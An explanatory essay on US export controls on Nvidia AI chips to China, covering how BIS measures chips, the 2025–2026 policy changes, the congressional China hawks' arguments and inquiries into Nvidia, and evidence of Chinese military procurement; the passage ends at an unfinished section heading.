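# China Hawks in Congress and the Military Case for AI Chip Controls

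## AI chips, US export controls and the members of Congress who want them tighter

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the rule. BIS writes and enforces export controls, which bar sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence. It justified the rule by citing what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its security services could do with the chips. The Trump administration has since relaxed the policy. A group of legislators from both parties wants Congress to tighten it again. Reporters call them China hawks because they treat China as a military adversary.

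Few of the hawks' arguments mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though much of the wider debate over chips depends on it. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and expects whoever has it first to gain a lasting advantage, has an obvious reason to keep the hardware from a rival. Many people do not expect that, or have no view. A timeline-free case is an argument that would give them good reason to support the controls too, without assuming anything about whether or when AGI will arrive.

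The case for export controls on AI chips holds only if the chips matter to the military and police uses that people cite, the controls keep a useful number of chips away from those uses, and the gain is worth the lost sales and whatever else the United States gives up.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia first sold for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces Nvidia's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph. These chips suit AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over.

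Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that AI chips have two uses, training and inference. Training develops a model by passing vast amounts of data through it, and inference runs the finished model to answer users.

Training a leading model on one chip would take centuries, so developers link many thousands of chips and run them together for weeks or months. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The largest data centre in operation in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the present dispute. Inference needs less calculation per request, but a popular service answers many requests, and each one runs on several chips together. Memory bandwidth,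 the speed at which data moves on and off the chip, often limits inference.

The US government can limit sales of these chips because American firms design the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines that chip factories need. China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, but according to Khawam its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want.

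### How a licence works, and how BIS measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods that includes advanced AI chips. A company that wants to send a listed chip to China must apply to BIS for a license, describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the application. The license requirement also covers re-exports from a third country and transfers from one holder to another inside China.

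Whether a controlled chip can be exported depends heavily on the review policy that BIS attaches to its entry on the control list. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, while case-by-case review has no such default. Switching from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can therefore open a market without removing any chips from the list.

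To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers used. Bit length is the count of binary digits in each number. AI work often uses short numbers of 8 or 16 bits, which are less exact and quicker to process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

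TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply and then add. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so multiplying the speed on a data sheet by the bit length gives the same score. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest one counts. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

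Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below that threshold. *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, from Tom's Hardware, reproduces a reseller's listing that rates the chip at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8. Either way the TPP is 2,368 (148 × 16, or 296 × 8), about half the threshold. The H20 also falls outside a second tier of the rule, which covers many chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and those from 1,600 upward if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

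Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H200, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros. BIS counts only performance without it. Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's servers, lists 3,958 with sparsity and 1,979 without. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times the H20's score.

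TPP predicts a chip's training performance better than its inference performance. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, fairly close to the H200's 4.8. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, put the H20 about 20 percent ahead at inference of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that the United States barred from China at the time. A chip with half the threshold's TPP can evidently be very good at running models that someone else has trained, which matters because an army or a police force may well have more use for running models than for training them.

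### From the 2022 rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. To justify it, BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. BIS said China was also using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI tools to track its citizens. Most applications to sell to China would face a presumption of denial.

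In the 2022 rule, BIS also commented on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research available to its military. BIS wrote that the policy makes it harder to tell which goods are for forbidden uses, and so weakens any control that depends on the seller knowing the use. BIS was referring to Americans who help Chinese chip factories, but the point also applies to the chips themselves. It is probably the best argument for restricting chips mainly by how powerful they are, with little regard to who is buying.

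In October 2023 BIS revised the rule. It dropped interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data with one another, as a test for restricted chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Slowing a chip's connections would no longer take it outside the rule. The revision also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers there. BIS also put more weight on AI itself, arguing that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

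The H20 was still legal to sell under the revised thresholds. The Trump administration announced a ban on it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and announced that it would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) ranks the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Khawam attributes the change to a theory held by the White House AI adviser David Sacks that the United States does better when Chinese AI runs on American chips. On this view, strict controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and push China to build its own supply.

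The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) wrote the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review for export from the United States to China. The H200 qualifies on both counts. (It would fail the first if BIS went by Nvidia's advertised speed, which works out at 31,664.)

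The exporter must meet a long list of conditions. It has to show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that the computing performance it ships to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, and name any customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, by renting them over the internet.

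By Khawam's figures, the cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories are expected to produce in 2026. In the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. But much of the control now depends on assurances about who the users are, and BIS said in 2022 that this was hard to establish. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, similarly object that once chips are inside China, their holders can redirect them.

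### The legislators

The China hawks in Congress do not seem to mind the name. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduces a news article that calls the progress of three chip bills a big win for "China hawks".

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. Eleven days after the H200 announcement, he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales similar to the one it has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Sacks publicly attacked the bill and that Mast replied, "I advise the opposite," after saying Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s to China.

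John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the floor. Bill Huizenga, also a Michigan Republican, leads the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by his office. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) lists Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, among the bill's original cosponsors and says Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads it in the Senate. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced plans for a Senate version of Mast's bill. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China, ABC News reported.

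These members disagree about much else, including AI regulation. In May 2025 Mast, Moolenaar and Huizenga voted for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and Krishnamoorthi voted against it. The AI provision was one clause in an enormous bill, so these votes are weak evidence of their views on it. The split between the parties was also short-lived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and Cotton, Banks and Warren all voted with the majority.

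Even on chips, the members who want tighter controls do not all give the same reason. Mast cites sales to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", in a post that Khawam quotes. Huizenga stresses smuggled chips that end up in state-controlled AI projects. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), Moolenaar calls AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power". His claim is broader, and close to McGuire's description of the controls as a way to maximise the American advantage in AI as a whole.

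The difference matters to someone with no view on AGI. They can check a reason based on a specific weapon, planning system or surveillance network against evidence about that use. The strength of a reason based on a general lead in AI depends on how valuable AI turns out to be, so anyone who relies on it heavily is making a forecast, even if they never mention AGI.

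## The House Select Committee and the reasons hawks give

Many of the hawks' public arguments come from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which has no power to pass or amend a bill. The House created the committee on 10 January 2023 through *H. Res. 11* (2023), which limits it to investigating China's economic, technological and security progress and recommending policy. The committee has 30 days to send any proposal for a law that it adopts to the relevant standing committee, such as Foreign Affairs. Standing committees are permanent and can amend a bill and send it to the full House for a vote.

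The case for creating the committee was much broader than chips. In the debate that day, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who became the first chair, argued that the Chinese Communist Party was a greater test for the United States than the Soviet Union had been, because of its aggression, its economic strength and the ties between the Chinese and American economies (Gallagher 2023, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*). John Moolenaar replaced him as chair in 2024. Raja Krishnamoorthi was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, until 2026, and Ro Khanna of California now holds that position, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*.

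The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* allow the chair to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, without a vote. A formal report needs a majority vote at a meeting, and members who disagree can attach their own views. Letters are quicker, and Moolenaar has signed some of the important ones alone, but they cannot force anyone to reply.

The Chip Security Act grew out of a recommendation by the select committee. In an April 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the committee recommended that BIS require location verification, a way to check where an exported chip is, for chips going to countries with a high risk of diversion to China. (Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user its licence does not allow.) By June, Moolenaar and other members had introduced the Act, which would require location verification.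 Moolenaar promoted the bill in his opening statement at the committee's hearing on AI, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee then passed it.

The committee's members cannot pass legislation themselves, so they write to persuade colleagues who can. The documents and testimony they collect are often new and valuable, but their descriptions of that evidence need more checking, as their longest-running chip investigation shows.

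### The inquiry into Nvidia

On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released the DeepSeek report and sent Nvidia a formal letter asking about its sales to China and South-East Asia. Most of their complaints about DeepSeek had little to do with chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to China, censoring its answers and training its model on material taken unlawfully from American models. They also said it had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which it might have got by evading US controls.

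The figure of 60,000 is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks. It is an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and half of the chips in it were H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the Commerce Department banned them on 15 April, the day before the report came out. Another 10,000 were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell to China until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. The remaining 20,000 were A100s and H100s. The 2022 rule covered both, but a Chinese company could have bought the A100s before it took effect, which leaves about 10,000 H100s that are hard to account for by direct legal sales.

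The committee had some evidence of a smuggling route through Singapore. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD 2025), the committee cited a Reuters story about three people whom Singapore had arrested for allegedly selling Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore charged them with fraud. The committee also pointed to Nvidia's accounts, which attributed a significant share of sales to Singapore but less than 2 percent of revenue to chips shipped there. This suggests that many buyers order through Singapore and take delivery elsewhere, but it doesn't show where the chips go.

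The House Select Committee on China wrote in its report that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia chips and that evidence of illegal imports was growing. Nine days later, its staff were less careful in the committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), writing that the report had revealed the illicit diversion of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek through shell companies and other sellers.

Documents from Nvidia changed the direction of the committee's inquiry. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, Moolenaar described how Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model more efficiently (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Nvidia staff had noted internally that the full training took only 2.788 million hours of H800 time. With 10,000 chips, that would take less than 12 days. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its own business customers.

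Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had no way of knowing how DeepSeek's models would be used, but he did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist when Nvidia helped it, and if it trained V3 on H800s, it could have bought all of them legally. Citing the Jamestown Foundation, another think tank, he wrote that the PLA and Chinese police had since begun using DeepSeek's models. If Nvidia could not foresee that, he argued, the assurances about military users that BIS's new H200 rule requires are worth little. He wanted Commerce to enforce the rule strictly, even if that meant no H200s went to China.

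I̶t is a good argument, but it supports a slightly different conclusion.

DeepSeek gives its models away, so the PLA can download and run them without using DeepSeek's chips. A truthful certificate about the chips would not have prevented that. The example suggests that checking buyers is not enough when an army can use a model that a civilian company trained, which strengthens the case for restricting chips by how powerful they are. However, no chip rule can stop people from downloading openly released models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House Select Committee on China in June 2025 that open release of American models works against the chip controls because Chinese users can download them.

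In November 2026 the inquiry turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026) excerpts a television interview in which Moolenaar said Megaspeed had obtained more than $12 billion worth of high-end chips. Investigators were looking into whether anyone had smuggled them into China. Moolenaar also asked why the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on its entity list, which names foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply. He said Megaspeed was working with Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

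By then Moolenaar was working with Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee. On 12 November the three chairmen asked Jensen Huang for the second time to appear before Congress. Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), though the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* lists him in that post again for its hearing on 3 December. The chairmen also wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Under Secretary Kessler at Commerce, according to the House Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). They used the same announcement to call on Congress to put four bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act,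 into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill.

Huang answered questions under oath on 1 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it stopped selling to it. A chief executive might reasonably leave such details to others, and Huang had named Teter as the person ultimately responsible for export compliance. But Teter did not supply them the next day. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar said that Teter could not give straight answers about compliance either, and that the two men's accounts differed on diversion and on military use of Nvidia's chips, but he did not say how.

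Moolenaar and Mast published the transcript on 4 December. The excerpts they chose for the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) include one in which, by their summary, Huang says he would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal. They took this as indifference to human rights. It also helps their case for legislation, since a seller who decides by legality will sell whatever Congress and BIS allow.

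After 20 months, the inquiry has produced good evidence that Nvidia's leaders know less about some very large customers than they need to in a system that relies on exporters' assurances. In his statements about the interviews, Moolenaar does not identify a particular sale that broke the law. The inquiry has also revealed little about how much the chips help the PLA, which is the part of the hawks' case that someone with no view on AGI most needs to check.

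### Twelve statements and the reasons in them

The hawks have no agreed list of reasons, but they have explained their views on particular occasions, and two of the most useful were outside the Select Committee. Mast and Senator Jim Banks spoke at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, on 25 June 2026, and *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) reports their remarks. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statements of the committee's chairman, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, and its ranking member, Elizabeth Warren.

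The table's twelve statements are a selection, so they can't be used to measure how often hawks give each reason. Moolenaar made five of them, and four of the twelve come from one hearing. "General lead" covers any appeal to economic strength, dominance or winning the AI race.

| Date | Speaker and source | PLA | Surveillance | Supercomputing or nuclear weapons | Economic or general lead | AGI or superintelligence |
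|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jan 2023 | Gallagher, opening of floor speech | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Moolenaar, House Select Committee on China press release | – | Yes, of Americans | – | – | – |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Moolenaar, House Select Committee on China hearing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Krishnamoorthi, same hearing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Ritchie Torres, same hearing | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
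| 25 Jun 2025 | Nathaniel Moran, same hearing | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| 28 Jan 2026 | Moolenaar, House Select Committee on China letter | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| 25 Jun 2026 | Mast and Banks, Senator Jim Banks's office | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Moolenaar, House Select Committee on China interview excerpts | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 2 Dec 2026 | Moolenaar, House Select Committee on China statement | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
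| 3 Dec 2026 | Scott, opening statement, Hendrix | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Warren, opening remarks, Hendrix | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Most speakers who mention the PLA also talk about a race or a general lead, so it is hard to tell how much weight each reason carries. If Moolenaar became convinced that the PLA gained almost nothing from Nvidia's chips, he could still want to keep them out of China to protect America's lead in AI, whereas someone who supports the controls only because of the PLA would have to change their mind.

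The empty column is surprising because BIS named nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles among its main reasons for the first rule in 2022. None of these twelve statements mentions China's use of supercomputers to design weapons, though Torres compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Other hawks may well still use the argument. DeepSeek and Megaspeed have probably given hawks more recent examples to talk about.

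Mast makes the most direct argument about the PLA. If chips go to Chinese companies, he said at the Hudson Institute, "I jump to the conclusion" that the military gets to use them too, because civilian and military computing power are the same. He is right that the same chip can do both jobs, but, as he more or less admits, he is assuming that the military does get to use them. Banks went further and said he hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China. Moolenaar was a little softer in his November interview. He said that policy has to distinguish between types of chips, and praised the administration for still banning sales of Nvidia's most advanced ones.

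### When hawks do talk about AGI

Most of the table's exceptions to the claim that hawks ignore AGI come from the Select Committee's hearing of 25 June 2025. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress. Five of the 14 members who spoke, three Democrats and two Republicans, brought up AGI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or AI that does its own research.

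Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He wanted developers in both the United States and China to hold back their systems until they knew they were safe, though an American law would have little power over a company in China.

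Although he was the committee's most prominent voice on AGI, his argument for chip controls did not depend on it. Later in the hearing, he said that Chinese companies use chips to modernise the military and to abuse human rights.

Others at the hearing did link export controls to the arrival of more powerful AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that "powerful AI", a major advance on the systems of the time, could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He urged Congress to strengthen export controls because the competition depends on computing power. His argument is openly based on a timeline, and his company competes with Chinese developers. Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He then asked Clark whether the 2022 controls had a fatal flaw, since they let China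 buy chips with high memory bandwidth.

Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could make use of AI that can carry out AI research while ensuring that Chinese systems did not gain the same ability, and what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, and Moran agreed. Given that concern, a control that delays China by two years is worth much more if such systems are three years away than if they are thirty years away.

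Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the United States itself might lose control of an advanced system, with consequences for everyone. Her question fits less easily with the idea of a race, and chip controls would slow only some of the developers who might cause such an accident. So people who take AGI seriously will not necessarily support the hawks, and some will be more interested in an agreement with China.

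Beall said the United States was in two contests with China: an ordinary struggle for economic, military and political advantage using AI tools, and a race to superintelligence. Most of the PLA and surveillance arguments concern the ordinary struggle, which has been going on for years and does not depend on AGI.

Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, told Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, that China was testing an "AI Commander" that could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. Mahnken replied that his main fear was that China's leaders would trust such tools too much and start a war they could not win. This scenario does not require AGI, or even especially good AI. However, it is not obviously a reason to withhold chips, because an overconfident army could be just as dangerous with a worse system.

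The committee's formal recommendations also mention AGI. In its DeepSeek report of April 2025, the committee asked the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI, such as AGI, and to identify the chip-smuggling networks that mattered most to that progress. It also asked national security agencies to prepare contingency plans. The ten requests before these covered export controls and Chinese models and did not rely on AGI. The committee seems to have treated AGI as something to watch for and based its case for controls on other things.

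A year later, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to practical use (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). This contradicts what Krishnamoorthi had said in June 2025. If Chan is right, an argument for controls that depends on China racing to AGI is somewhat weaker, though Chinese companies could still pursue AGI without the government making it a goal. Arguments about the PLA and police using AI would be largely unaffected, since those are practical uses.

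### Scott, Warren and the language of late 2026

Scott opened the Senate hearing by saying that the race to "control machine intelligence" would have a winner. He said that American sovereignty and dominance "for generations to come" were at stake, as well as market share.

It seems fairest to label this argument "unclear" on AGI. It sounds like an argument about AGI because a victory that lasts for generations is much easier to imagine if AI becomes powerful enough to keep its owner ahead. In most industries, a company or country that falls behind can catch up. But Scott did not mention AGI or say when anyone would win, and politicians have often talked about older technologies in similar terms. The specific problems he raised were smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

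The hawks' language changed over 2026, though not clearly towards AGI. In January Moolenaar wrote at length about Chinese soldiers and police using DeepSeek. By December he was talking mostly about smuggling, Chinese espionage and whether Nvidia's leaders took either seriously. His statement on Teter mentioned the PLA only in a phrase near the end. He still raised repression in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026) on 1 December, which criticised Huang for claiming to know nothing about the persecution of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but he did not connect it to chips.

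The change may reflect the occasions more than members' beliefs. The June 2025 hearing was about where AI was heading, so it invited questions about AGI, while the sessions in December 2026 were about one company's sales. Krishnamoorthi was also no longer ranking member by then. His successor, Khanna, had asked about safety testing and jobs at the 2025 hearing. At a hearing in April 2026, he pressed witnesses on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

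The focus on smuggling makes the hawks' case easier to agree with, because few people will defend breaking the law. Evidence of smuggling is a reason to enforce the controls better if they are worth having, but it cannot show that they are. The smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want the chips badly enough to take risks, though they might want them for civilian uses such as chatbots.

Warren, who does not share Scott's enthusiasm for the race, said at the same hearing that Congress needed to rein in the unlimited development of AI. But she added that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had never met an American who believed "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us".

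Warren's sentence is close to a case for chip controls that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. She was talking about views on regulation, but her point applies equally to views on AGI, since people who expect it next year and people who think it is a fantasy can both object to arming a rival. But almost everyone already agrees with her, including many who want to sell the chips and deny that the sales would arm a rival. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chip technology, a remark Moolenaar quoted in his January letter from the House Select Committee on China. Whether Huang is right depends on what the PLA does with AI and whether it needs Nvidia's chips to do it.

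## How chips are said to reach the Chinese military

According to the hawks, an American chip is first sold to a Chinese company or university. The PLA then buys the chip, rents time on it or uses an AI model that someone else trained on it, which helps the PLA with command, targeting, drones, cyber operations or logistics. The best evidence for this comes from the thousands of requests for contract bids that the PLA publishes. Units are often surprisingly frank in these requests about what they want, but the requests are much less useful for finding out what the units got and whether it worked.

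### Chinese companies and military-civil fusion

Mast assumes, on the basis of military-civil fusion, that the Chinese military can use whatever Chinese companies have. There is good evidence that private companies supply the PLA. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 338 organisations that supply the PLA with AI-related goods and services. It found that nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies had won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two categories of supplier, and two-thirds of them were less than about 15 years old.

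CSET could not tell whether the government's policy had caused this. The PLA may simply be buying from whoever makes the best software, as other armed forces do. The cause hardly matters for a chip rule, because if many young private companies sell AI to the PLA, a rule that only stops sales to the old state arms makers will miss many of the PLA's suppliers. But this is not enough to establish Mast's conclusion. A company can sell software to the PLA without giving it access to a data centre, and most Chinese companies that use AI chips may have no military customers.

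Hawks also point to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress required in the 2021 NDAA. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026) reports that the list grew to 188 entities in June 2026, from roughly 130 a year earlier. The additions included Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The House Select Committee responded that no American company should do business with anyone on the list. Alibaba denied being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion.

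The Pentagon's published reasons do not settle that dispute. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases the designations of both Alibaba and Baidu on an indirect affiliation with the commission that oversees state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The department does cite an affiliation with the PLA for other companies, such as the camera maker Hikvision and the server maker Sugon. Officials may well have classified evidence about Alibaba, but the public notice contains nothing about chips or work for the armed forces.

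The list does not ban chip sales either. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the law that created it specified no immediate consequences for listed companies. But anyone who trades with one runs a greater risk of breaking other rules, including those on exports to military users.

### Buying the chips

CSET's 2022 paper *Silicon Twist* is a useful baseline because it covers 2020, when Chinese companies could still buy almost any AI chip. CSET examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published that year, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, counting some specialised processors as well as GPUs. American companies such as Nvidia and Intel had designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

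CSET concluded that rules aimed at particular buyers were probably not enough, partly because the PLA often buys finished AI systems from companies and universities that have bought the chips themselves. It suggested controlling chips by their technical features, as BIS did in October 2022. But it warned that a complete embargo on AI chips would alienate America's partners and endanger the American chip industry.

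In June 2026, WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a much larger review. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* describes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Air Force, the Rocket Force and the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare.

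These are counts of records, and a single record can cover one chip or hundreds. Not every record shows that someone evaded the controls. Some of the A100 records may date from before the 2022 rule, and Nvidia could export A800s to China until the autumn of 2023. The 58 H100 records are stronger evidence of evasion, because the rule took effect at about the time Nvidia began shipping that chip.

WireScreen's title also overstates what its records show. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out that the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, but not the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Delivery is likely in many cases, since suppliers want to be paid.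 But "irrefutably" is too strong, because WireScreen also found tenders that failed, and a Cyberspace Force research institute had to relist some of its bids in another form.

The Wire China, a news magazine, examined one of the contracts. In 2022 Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a bid worth about $117,000 to supply a Cyberspace Force unit with data-processing accelerators. The records do not show whether it delivered them. In 2024, however, the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, which suggests that officials had stronger evidence than the bid alone.

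Completed purchases by universities are easier to find. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Both universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the defence industry.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired between July 2025 and January 2026. It says most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Some of those ties are rather loose. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a tender, not yet awarded, from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a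 container terminal by remote control. The university's military connection is that it has supplied a ship-design institute ultimately owned by a state shipbuilder.

Researchers have clear evidence of a military purpose for the chips sought by PLA units, but little evidence that the chips were delivered. They can be more confident that chips reached universities, though they often have to infer the military purpose. The documents also don't show when the chips left the United States. In a 2025 review of Chinese military tenders, patents and papers, carried by TechCentral, Reuters could not determine whether the PLA and its affiliates had stockpiled their Nvidia chips before the controls began.

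### Renting the computing

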